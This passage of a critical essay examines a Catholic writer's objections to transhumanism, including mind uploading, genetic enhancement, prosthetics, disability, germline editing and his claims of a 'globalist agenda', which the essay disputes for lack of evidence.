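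Missed dates discredit a forecast without showing that the goal is impossible. They do undermine Kurzweil's picture, in which people keep pace with machines by merging with them, because the machines have advanced quickly while the merger has hardly begun. Cortina could press this point, but he tends to take transhumanist forecasts at face value. In 2015 he asked whether Itskov's plan was science fiction and answered "perhaps". In 2024, when a transhumanist described a "personal exocortex in the cloud", an external extension of the brain, he replied that the process seemed to have begun already and to be "unstoppable".

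### Would the uploaded person be you?

Cortina's reply comes from Exaudi's *Cyberimmortality*, where he reconstructs a conversation he had with an unnamed transhumanist before speaking at a Madrid event on immortality and eternal youth in July 2024. The event was part of a project named after Tithonus, who in Greek myth received endless life without endless youth and withered away. De Grey offers roughly the reverse, youth without a guarantee against death. The transhumanist wanted neither, and hoped to move the mind to a computer.

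Mind uploading assumes that a person is a pattern of information. González López illustrates this with the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's criterion that someone is truly dead only when the brain structures that hold memory and personality cannot be restored even in principle. The usual objection is that uploading only makes a copy. Catalunya Religió's *Transhumanisme* (2017), a report on a talk that Cortina led, describes the product as an exact copy of the brain. If the scan leaves a woman unharmed, her copy wakes up in the computer, but she is still going to die. If the scan destroys her brain, she seems no better off.

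The transhumanist in Cortina's dialogue answers that the exocortex would begin as a third hemisphere in constant contact with the other two and take over their work over a few decades, so there would be no single moment at which anyone made a copy. Cortina asks whether our identity would persist. The transhumanist assures him that "we will continue to be us", and Cortina moves on to the new inequalities he fears. He never asks how anyone could tell whether a mind had gradually moved or had gradually disappeared while a good imitation replaced it. He has good reason to ask, because he sees the person as a unity of body and soul.

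Cortina objects that transhumanists, like the ancient Gnostics, see the body as a cage for the true self, and that their project repeats the sin of pride by seeking to be like God without grace. The first charge fits his partner in the dialogue, who believes that brains pick up a universal consciousness like antennas and that we shall become "cybernetic deities". It doesn't fit de Grey, who wants to look after the bodies people already have. The charge of pride assumes that God exists, and even a believer would need a way to distinguish medicine motivated by pride from ordinary medicine.

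### Lasting and living eternally

Cortina takes the central distinction in his treatment of death from Melloni. Borrowing from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Melloni separates growth in quantity, which stays on the same level, from growth in quality, which reaches a new one. He concludes that lasting is not the same as immortality. In the 2024 dialogue, Cortina says he hopes for eternal life with God rather than cyber-immortality, and regards death as the door to that life.

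This distinction shows that transhumanists are not offering what Christians hope for, since even a billion years in a simulation would be more of the same kind of life. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse the extra years, just as the hope of heaven is no reason to refuse antibiotics. González López reports the theologian Jan-Olav Henriksen's view that longer life need not conflict with Christian hope, although it might change how people experience themselves and one another. For someone who expects nothing after death, the life Christians hope for isn't an available alternative to a long one.

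In his 2019 article, Cortina asks whether there can be a Christian transhumanism, but he never quite answers yes or no. Most of the article relays a lecture by Miriam Fernández on two nineteenth-century Russian thinkers. Nikolai Fyodorov, a fervent Christian, thought that humanity's common task was to conquer death through science, and that this had to include raising everyone who had already died. He thought immortality for only the living and their descendants would be a partial victory, because we would have left the people who gave us life in their graves. This is a moving objection to Itskov, but not a decisive one, because a new cure does not wrong those who died before it. Vladimir Solovyov replied that the way to the Kingdom of God is religious, not scientific. Cortina sides with Solovyov. He thinks people should go beyond themselves and work together to transform the world, but that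 its transfiguration depends on God's will alone.

In *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?*, González López (2025) answers that a critical and moderate Christian transhumanism is possible on three conditions, which he adapts from the philosopher Benedikt Göcke. It must not let technology replace salvation through Christ. Its ends and means must serve the flourishing of persons and their communion with God. In practice, it must put justice and the common good first and prefer treatments that heal. He warns against what the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters calls "technosalvation", trusting machines to give what only grace can.

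A transhumanist might say that this is Catholic medical ethics under a new name. The healing condition is also hard to apply. González López says that many enhancements of healthy people fail this condition because they don't act on a damaged part of the body, yet he would allow some strengthening of the immune system, which need not be damaged either. His approach is still more useful than Cortina's, because he judges treatments separately from the hopes people attach to them. De Grey's repairs might count as healing, since de Grey's theory treats an ageing body as damaged, but uploading would fail because it discards the body.

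### Choosing a happier child

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering. He argues that humans evolved to survive and pass on their genes, not to be happy, so lasting improvement requires changing those genes. Since chance already determines which genes a child inherits, he thinks we should at least improve the child's odds.

Cortina presents a dilemma in which a doctor tells prospective parents that they can choose how prone their child will be to depression, anxiety, jealousy and anger, and how easily the child will feel pain. Transhumanists say the parents would probably not choose a high risk of chronic depression. Cortina invites readers to reflect on the case but gives no answer before moving on to the Transhumanist Declaration, the prospects for worldwide abundance and the sharing economy.

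Cortina replies with a general view of happiness. He asks whether we really expect to find it in virtual realities, or whether altruism and sharing fulfil us most. He quotes the entrepreneur Joan Cos, who complains that transhumanism lacks heart, emotion and care for relationships. Thubten Wangchen says that people are born able to reach wisdom and happiness through inner work. Some evidence supports the claim about giving. Dunn, Aknin and Norton reported in Science in 2008 that people told to spend a small sum on others were happier that evening than people told to spend it on themselves.

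None of this answers Pearce's argument, which is about genes and mood, not virtual reality. Severe depression also makes it hard to do much of what Cortina recommends, such as giving, enjoying company and doing inner work. If happiness comes from generosity and spiritual growth, parents have a reason to want a child who is capable of both, so Cortina's view of happiness supports using genetics to improve the odds.

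Cortina could have given better replies. No doctor can make the offer in the dilemma. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium reported in Cell almost 700 genetic variants associated with depression, most with tiny effects, and changing many of them at once could have unforeseeable consequences. He could also have objected to selecting embryos, since parents who do so have a different child rather than sparing a particular child from depression, and Catholic teaching forbids discarding the other embryos.

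Cortina could also have accepted the point about depression and resisted the rest. Preventing a crippling illness is a much smaller step than abolishing suffering, and his remarks about love are a stronger objection to the second. Someone who loves a friend grieves when the friend dies, and it is hard to see how the grief could be removed without changing the love. Pearce answers that people would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but would never be miserable.

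In a 2019 article in the British Journal of Anaesthesia, Habib and colleagues described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who has a rare genetic make-up and feels almost no pain or anxiety. She had worked as a teacher and raised a family, which is evidence against the fear that such people must be emotionally cold. But she had also burned herself without noticing, so parents who chose a very high pain threshold for their child would be taking a serious risk.

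## Which technologies would he accept, and what does he propose instead?

Cortina does not want to keep technology out of the human body. In the Santander paper he describes four classes of emerging technology, which he thinks a global ethics should help people tell apart:

1. Some serve integral human development, the growth of the whole person and of humanity together.
2. Some reduce or "legitimately" overcome a disability that comes from an illness or an accident.
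3. Some multiply a healthy person's physical or mental performance.
4. Some have effects that are plainly undesirable for human beings or for humanity.

Cortina clearly welcomes technologies that serve development or overcome a disability. His only comment on enhancing healthy people is that probably not everything we can do will be good for us. But according to the biographical note to his lecture *Ètica global per un futur singular* (2016), he supports augmented capacities on condition that people keep their dignity, freedom and spiritual dimension.

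A single device can belong to several classes, because some classes depend on its results (whether it serves development or does harm) and others on who uses it (whether it overcomes a disability or boosts a healthy person's abilities).

### Two artificial legs

An artificial leg is a good test case, though Cortina doesn't use the example. Suppose a woman loses a leg and gets an artificial one that lets her walk again. It overcomes a disability, and if it helps her return to her work and friends, it also serves her development as a whole person.

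If her new leg lets her run faster than a natural one would, it is both therapy and enhancement, because she began with a disability and ended above the normal range. A healthy sprinter who asked a surgeon to replace a sound leg with the fast one would clearly be seeking only enhancement. The sprinter would lose a healthy limb, and most surgeons would refuse.

It is often hard to say whether an artificial leg is better than a natural one. The German long jumper Markus Rehm, who lost a leg below the knee in a wakeboarding accident, jumped 8.72 metres in 2023, further than the 8.41 metres that won the Olympic title in Tokyo. Willwacher and colleagues reported in Scientific Reports in 2017 that elite long jumpers with a below-the-knee prosthesis have a slower run-up but a more effective take-off than jumpers without one. The Court of Arbitration for Sport has had to decide case by case. In 2008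 it let the sprinter Oscar Pistorius race on blades, because officials had not proved that they gave him an overall advantage. In 2020 it ruled against the blades of another sprinter, Blake Leeper, which made him several inches taller than he would have been with natural legs.

Cortina does not consistently separate medical treatment from enhancement. In the newspaper El País, Cortina and Serra (2016) list changes that would turn us into transhumans. The list includes prostheses "in the style of Blade Runner" that give us superpowers, but also stem-cell treatments that regenerate old or damaged tissue. For a patient with a damaged heart, such a treatment would be ordinary medicine.

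The newspaper illustrated their article with a photograph of the athlete and model Aimee Mullins, who was born without fibula bones and lost both lower legs as a baby. Cortina's wording, "an illness or an accident", fits her badly, though he surely wouldn't deny her artificial legs. She owns several pairs and can change her height by switching between them, which goes beyond therapy but doesn't seem to harm anyone.

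Comparing the fast leg with a natural one therefore doesn't show whether anyone should have it. It matters more whether the leg puts other people at a disadvantage and whether they can refuse one. The woman's fast leg gives her no power over her neighbours. But if a delivery company hired only people with such legs, healthy workers would be under pressure to give up a limb, and the technology would then belong among those with plainly undesirable effects.

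### Disability in *Singulares*

When Cortina (2016) announced *Singulares*, he said the book explains how biotechnology will break down the limits between high abilities, ordinary abilities and disabilities. Its subtitle refers to people with "functional diversity", a term that Spanish disability activists proposed in 2005 because it doesn't suggest a defect.

In slides for a course in Santander that September, Cortina applies the term to everyone, including people with physical or intellectual disabilities, people with high or ordinary natural abilities, and people whose abilities biotechnology has augmented. He says none of these circumstances defines a person, because what matters most is "what the person is". If augmented people are one more example of human diversity, then augmentation by itself doesn't stop anyone from being human, though Cortina doesn't draw this conclusion.

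The projects he presents from the book are practical:

- Children with autism work on emotional and social skills using LEGO and KIBO robots.
- An adapted laundry creates jobs for people with disabilities.
- A magnetic loop at the Liceu, Barcelona's opera house, makes performances accessible to people with hearing loss.
- A system called AutonoMe records the emotional state of people who depend heavily on others.

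None of these raises anyone above the normal range. The loop changes a building and the laundry changes a workplace, but neither changes the person's body, a reminder that a disability depends partly on surroundings. AutonoMe is a harder case because someone who cannot speak may be unable to refuse having their feelings recorded. Cortina's slides quote a European Parliament committee that wanted law on robotics to protect privacy and autonomy, but he doesn't apply this to the project.

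Disabled people also disagree about which disabilities technology should overcome. Some deaf parents, for example, turn down cochlear implants for their children because they regard sign language as the basis of a culture. In a July 2015 interview with the magazine Ethic, Cortina said the problem is who decides which capacities are good. He asked whether we would discard "the imperfect" from the start, but he didn't say who should decide. His idea of diversity suggests that the people concerned should have the largest say.

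He also said in that interview that enhancement would create new disabilities. He argued that someone who speaks only one language already falls behind, and that a chip that taught many languages would leave people without it further behind. If the normal range rises in this way, interventions that now count as enhancement will later count as therapy, and a rule that permits only therapy will permit more of them over time.

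### Serra's case against germline editing

In his 2020 article, Cortina approvingly quotes Serra's case against germline editing. Serra wants to conserve our genetic inheritance, and thinks codes of bioethics forbid heritable changes for that reason. He adds that every day we learn more about the genome but also discover more that we don't know.

He is partly right about the codes. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of descendants. The convention's explanatory report describes the deliberate production of people with chosen characteristics as the ultimate fear, which is close to Serra's worry.

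However, his argument about inheritance doesn't count against every edit. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a patient's own blood stem cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. But if both parents have the most common form of the disease, all their children will have it too. Editing an embryo might give such a child the version of the gene that most people carry, which would hardly threaten humanity's genetic inheritance.

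Serra's point about ignorance does apply to this couple. An edit can hit the wrong part of the genome, and later generations would inherit the mistake. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The girls were not ill, other ways of preventing infection existed, and he could not be sure that he had changed all their cells as he intended. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Ignorance is a good reason for a ban now, but it would be a weaker one if the technique became reliable.

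### Who should set the limits?

In his 2013 article, Cortina argues that conscience, moral principles and "an advanced and just democracy" should keep a few posthumans from dominating everyone else. The El País article similarly warns of a "noocracy", an undemocratic elite that would rule by superior intelligence.

The three authorities can disagree. A majority might vote for enhancements that Cortina rejects on grounds of conscience, and he thinks natural law binds majorities too. But the fear of domination doesn't depend on natural law, because anyone who values political equality has a reason to prevent a small group from gaining permanent power over the rest.

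The best reply is that domination comes from unequal access, so governments should distribute enhancements instead of forbidding them. Literacy once gave a small class great power, and states ended that advantage by paying for schools. Cortina can answer that the first people to become much more intelligent might use their lead to stop others from catching up, which no literate class ever fully managed to do. This is a strong argument for watching the most powerful enhancements closely, but not for restricting a faster leg or a treatment that is cheap and available to everyone from the start.

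Anyone who worries about unequal abilities could start with education and food. Ricard Solé, a physicist and biologist whom Cortina quotes in 2020, writes that a world with adequate education would probably already be posthuman, and that thousands of children lose their potential every day because they have no school or not enough food.

Cortina is a lawyer, but he offers few legal details. He told Hogar de la Madre that we need scientific criteria, ethical principles and laws to prevent the unwanted effects of emerging technologies, and he proposed a Universal Declaration of Human Values. He didn't say what the declaration would forbid, who would enforce it, or what it would add to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, on which he and Serra rely in El País. He also didn't mention that Spain had ratified the Oviedo Convention, or that the Spanish criminal code already draws a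 line between therapy and enhancement that judges can apply. Article 159 punishes people who alter the human genotype for any purpose other than removing or reducing serious defects or diseases.

*Fronteras movedizas del "hombre mejorado"* (2021), Fundación Pablo VI's summary of an online seminar at which Cortina was the main speaker, contains a more specific proposal. The summary mixes his talk with the discussion, so not every idea in it is his. It names two possible red lines: genetic manipulation for enhancement, and the merging of the human body and mind with machines. The second is too broad, because it would cover a cochlear implant, which connects a machine to the nervous system to help someone hear and which Cortina's four classes would allow.

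Participants in the seminar also considered how a country that restricts enhancement may fall behind countries that don't, a problem his earlier calls for limits had not addressed. They discussed Elon Musk's brain implants, which were then being tested in monkeys. The implants might one day relieve chronic pain, but an army might also put them into soldiers. The participants wanted regulation that protects people's dignity and encourages innovation, but they didn't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

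### What advanced humanism offers

Cortina's alternative begins with a universal ethics. In *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo*, Díez Bosch (2017) reports that this ethics would bring together humanity's principles and values, and that Cortina bases it on Christian humanism. She also reports that he supports enhancement with limits. "Everything is permitted to us, but not everything is good for us," he told her, adapting a line of St Paul. On this view, people should judge what a technology will do to them even when no law forbids it.

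Cortina's humanism also includes integral ecology, which he takes from Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015). Francis argues that environmental and social problems are connected, and he criticises the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating every problem as one of technical control. Cortina applies this to the human body. By this standard, a treatment that lengthened some lives by using up resources that others need would be unacceptable, even if it satisfied every patient. As a planner, Cortina is used to considering how a project affects its surroundings. He also recommends biomimetics, the design of objects and processes that imitate nature, as a way to combine technology and ecology.

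Advanced humanism also aims to connect "the brain with the heart". Cortina uses the phrase often. In the Santander paper he quotes it from the Buddhist monk Thubten Wangchen, who meant that people should unite love and compassion with wisdom. By 2018 Cortina was giving it a Christian meaning. He told Hogar de la Madre that faith illuminates reason, and that he wants "+H", more human people, instead of the transhumanists' "H+".

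He presents this as a middle way. The Santander paper proposes a wise integration of the new technologies with the outlook of those who want to conserve human nature, provided that both respect human dignity and freedom and the dignity of nature. He fears that dehumanising technology would provoke a backlash, and he imagines communities of "humanish" who reject all artificial enhancement, as he thinks the Amish reject industrial technology. In fact, Amish church communities discuss what a particular device would do to family and communal life, then accept it, refuse it or allow it with restrictions. Many let members use a telephone but keep it out of the house. They come closer than any government to the collective judgement Cortina recommends, but a member who defies the community may face shunning.

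On this view, people flourish when they develop body, mind, spirit and relationships together, which includes cultivating an inner life, looking after the weak and taking responsibility for the Earth. People with disabilities can live this way, and a high IQ doesn't guarantee that someone will. Much of this would appeal to an unbeliever, but Cortina sees earthly flourishing as only part of a longer journey. In Exaudi's *Technocratic Paradigm vs. Comprehensive Human Development*, he describes human beings as pilgrims whose goal is to become "blessed" in heaven, and he offers this in place of the posthuman. The comparison is uneven because a person can seek both a better memory and heaven.

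### Mejía's Catholic transhumanism

The Catholic philosopher Ricardo Mejía Fernández shares Cortina's concern for the whole person but makes a different proposal. In *Transhumanismo integral* (2025), he sets out to connect transhumanism with the humanist tradition, which he finds echoed in it repeatedly. He criticises humanists for hiding behind the superiority of the humanities and boasting of a glorious past, and says that humanism can no longer be what it was. Ediciones Encuentro's table of contents for the book lists a chapter titled "For an authentic transhumanism", which replaces the transitional human with an integral human "open to the real".

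Cortina told Hogar de la Madre that transhumanism "is not a humanism but something else". Mejía is more convincing on this point. Julian Huxley wanted man to remain man, and Bostrom values health, knowledge and emotional life, as humanists always have. Mejía can start from these shared values and ask whether a given technology serves them. Cortina does the same when he discusses particular devices, but he makes agreement harder by treating the whole movement as an enemy of humanism.

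Cortina's label does have the advantage of keeping the disagreement clear. Someone who expects intelligence to leave biology behind may use humanist language to describe a future without human beings, and Cortina refuses to call this humanism. Mejía needs a way to tell which transhumanists belong to the tradition he wants to renew.

### From concentrated power to a "globalist agenda"

Cortina's account of who is behind transhumanism has changed a good deal. In the 2015 Ethic interview, he described himself as a techno-optimist and said we should not slow this stage of evolution. In January 2016, he and Serra blamed the "neoliberal" project and warned that people might become products serving private interests, the market or war. By February 2020, Cortina wrote in his own voice that "the globalist agenda of transhumanism" was advancing unstoppably.

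Some of what worries him is well documented. In 2018 he pointed out that large technology companies collect our data in return for services that seem free, and he asked who organises this knowledge and on what principles. A US federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Google founded Calico, a company that studies ageing, and Musk owns much of the brain-implant company Neuralink. A few rich companies and individuals therefore have great influence over which technologies reach the rest of us.

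Cortina is less reliable on the details. He told Hogar de la Madre that NASA, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Apple and "Internet" belong to Singularity University, a Californian institution that teaches about fast-growing technologies. Google helped fund it and NASA rented it space, but Cortina gives no source for the others, and the internet is not an organisation. He also said that some Swedish companies require their workers to carry a microchip, and compared this to the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. However, the chips were voluntary at Epicenter, the Stockholm business centre that made them famous.

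He has much less evidence for his claim of a coordinated agenda. In 2020 he supports it with a list of technologies entering our bodies and minds, including artificial intelligence, robotics and biomimetics, all three of which he had recommended five years earlier. The list shows that technology is advancing, but not that anyone is directing it.

In the Exaudi article he goes further, connecting transhumanism with a "globalitarianism" that rests on a multipolar New World Order and the United Nations' 2030 Agenda. He offers a Christian "2033 agenda" in reply. He cites no document, meeting or payment as evidence of a connection. UN member states adopted the 2030 Agenda in 2015, with 17 goals on matters such as poverty, hunger, health and inequality, none of which includes human enhancement. A multipolar world also has several rival centres of power, which makes a single plan less likely.

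The enhanced elite that Cortina fears could emerge without a coordinated plan, as companies pursue profits and governments seek stronger armies. The bishops he addressed in June 2024 had a text by Bostrom to discuss, which dealt with access to the benefits of technology. People can debate access using public evidence, without first establishing whether anyone is secretly in control.

If competition is the cause, governments can break up monopolies, pay for wider access and agree on common limits, so that no country loses by being careful. Such limits would need the kind of international cooperation that produced the 1948 Declaration, so Cortina's suspicion of the UN's later agenda is a practical problem for his own proposal.
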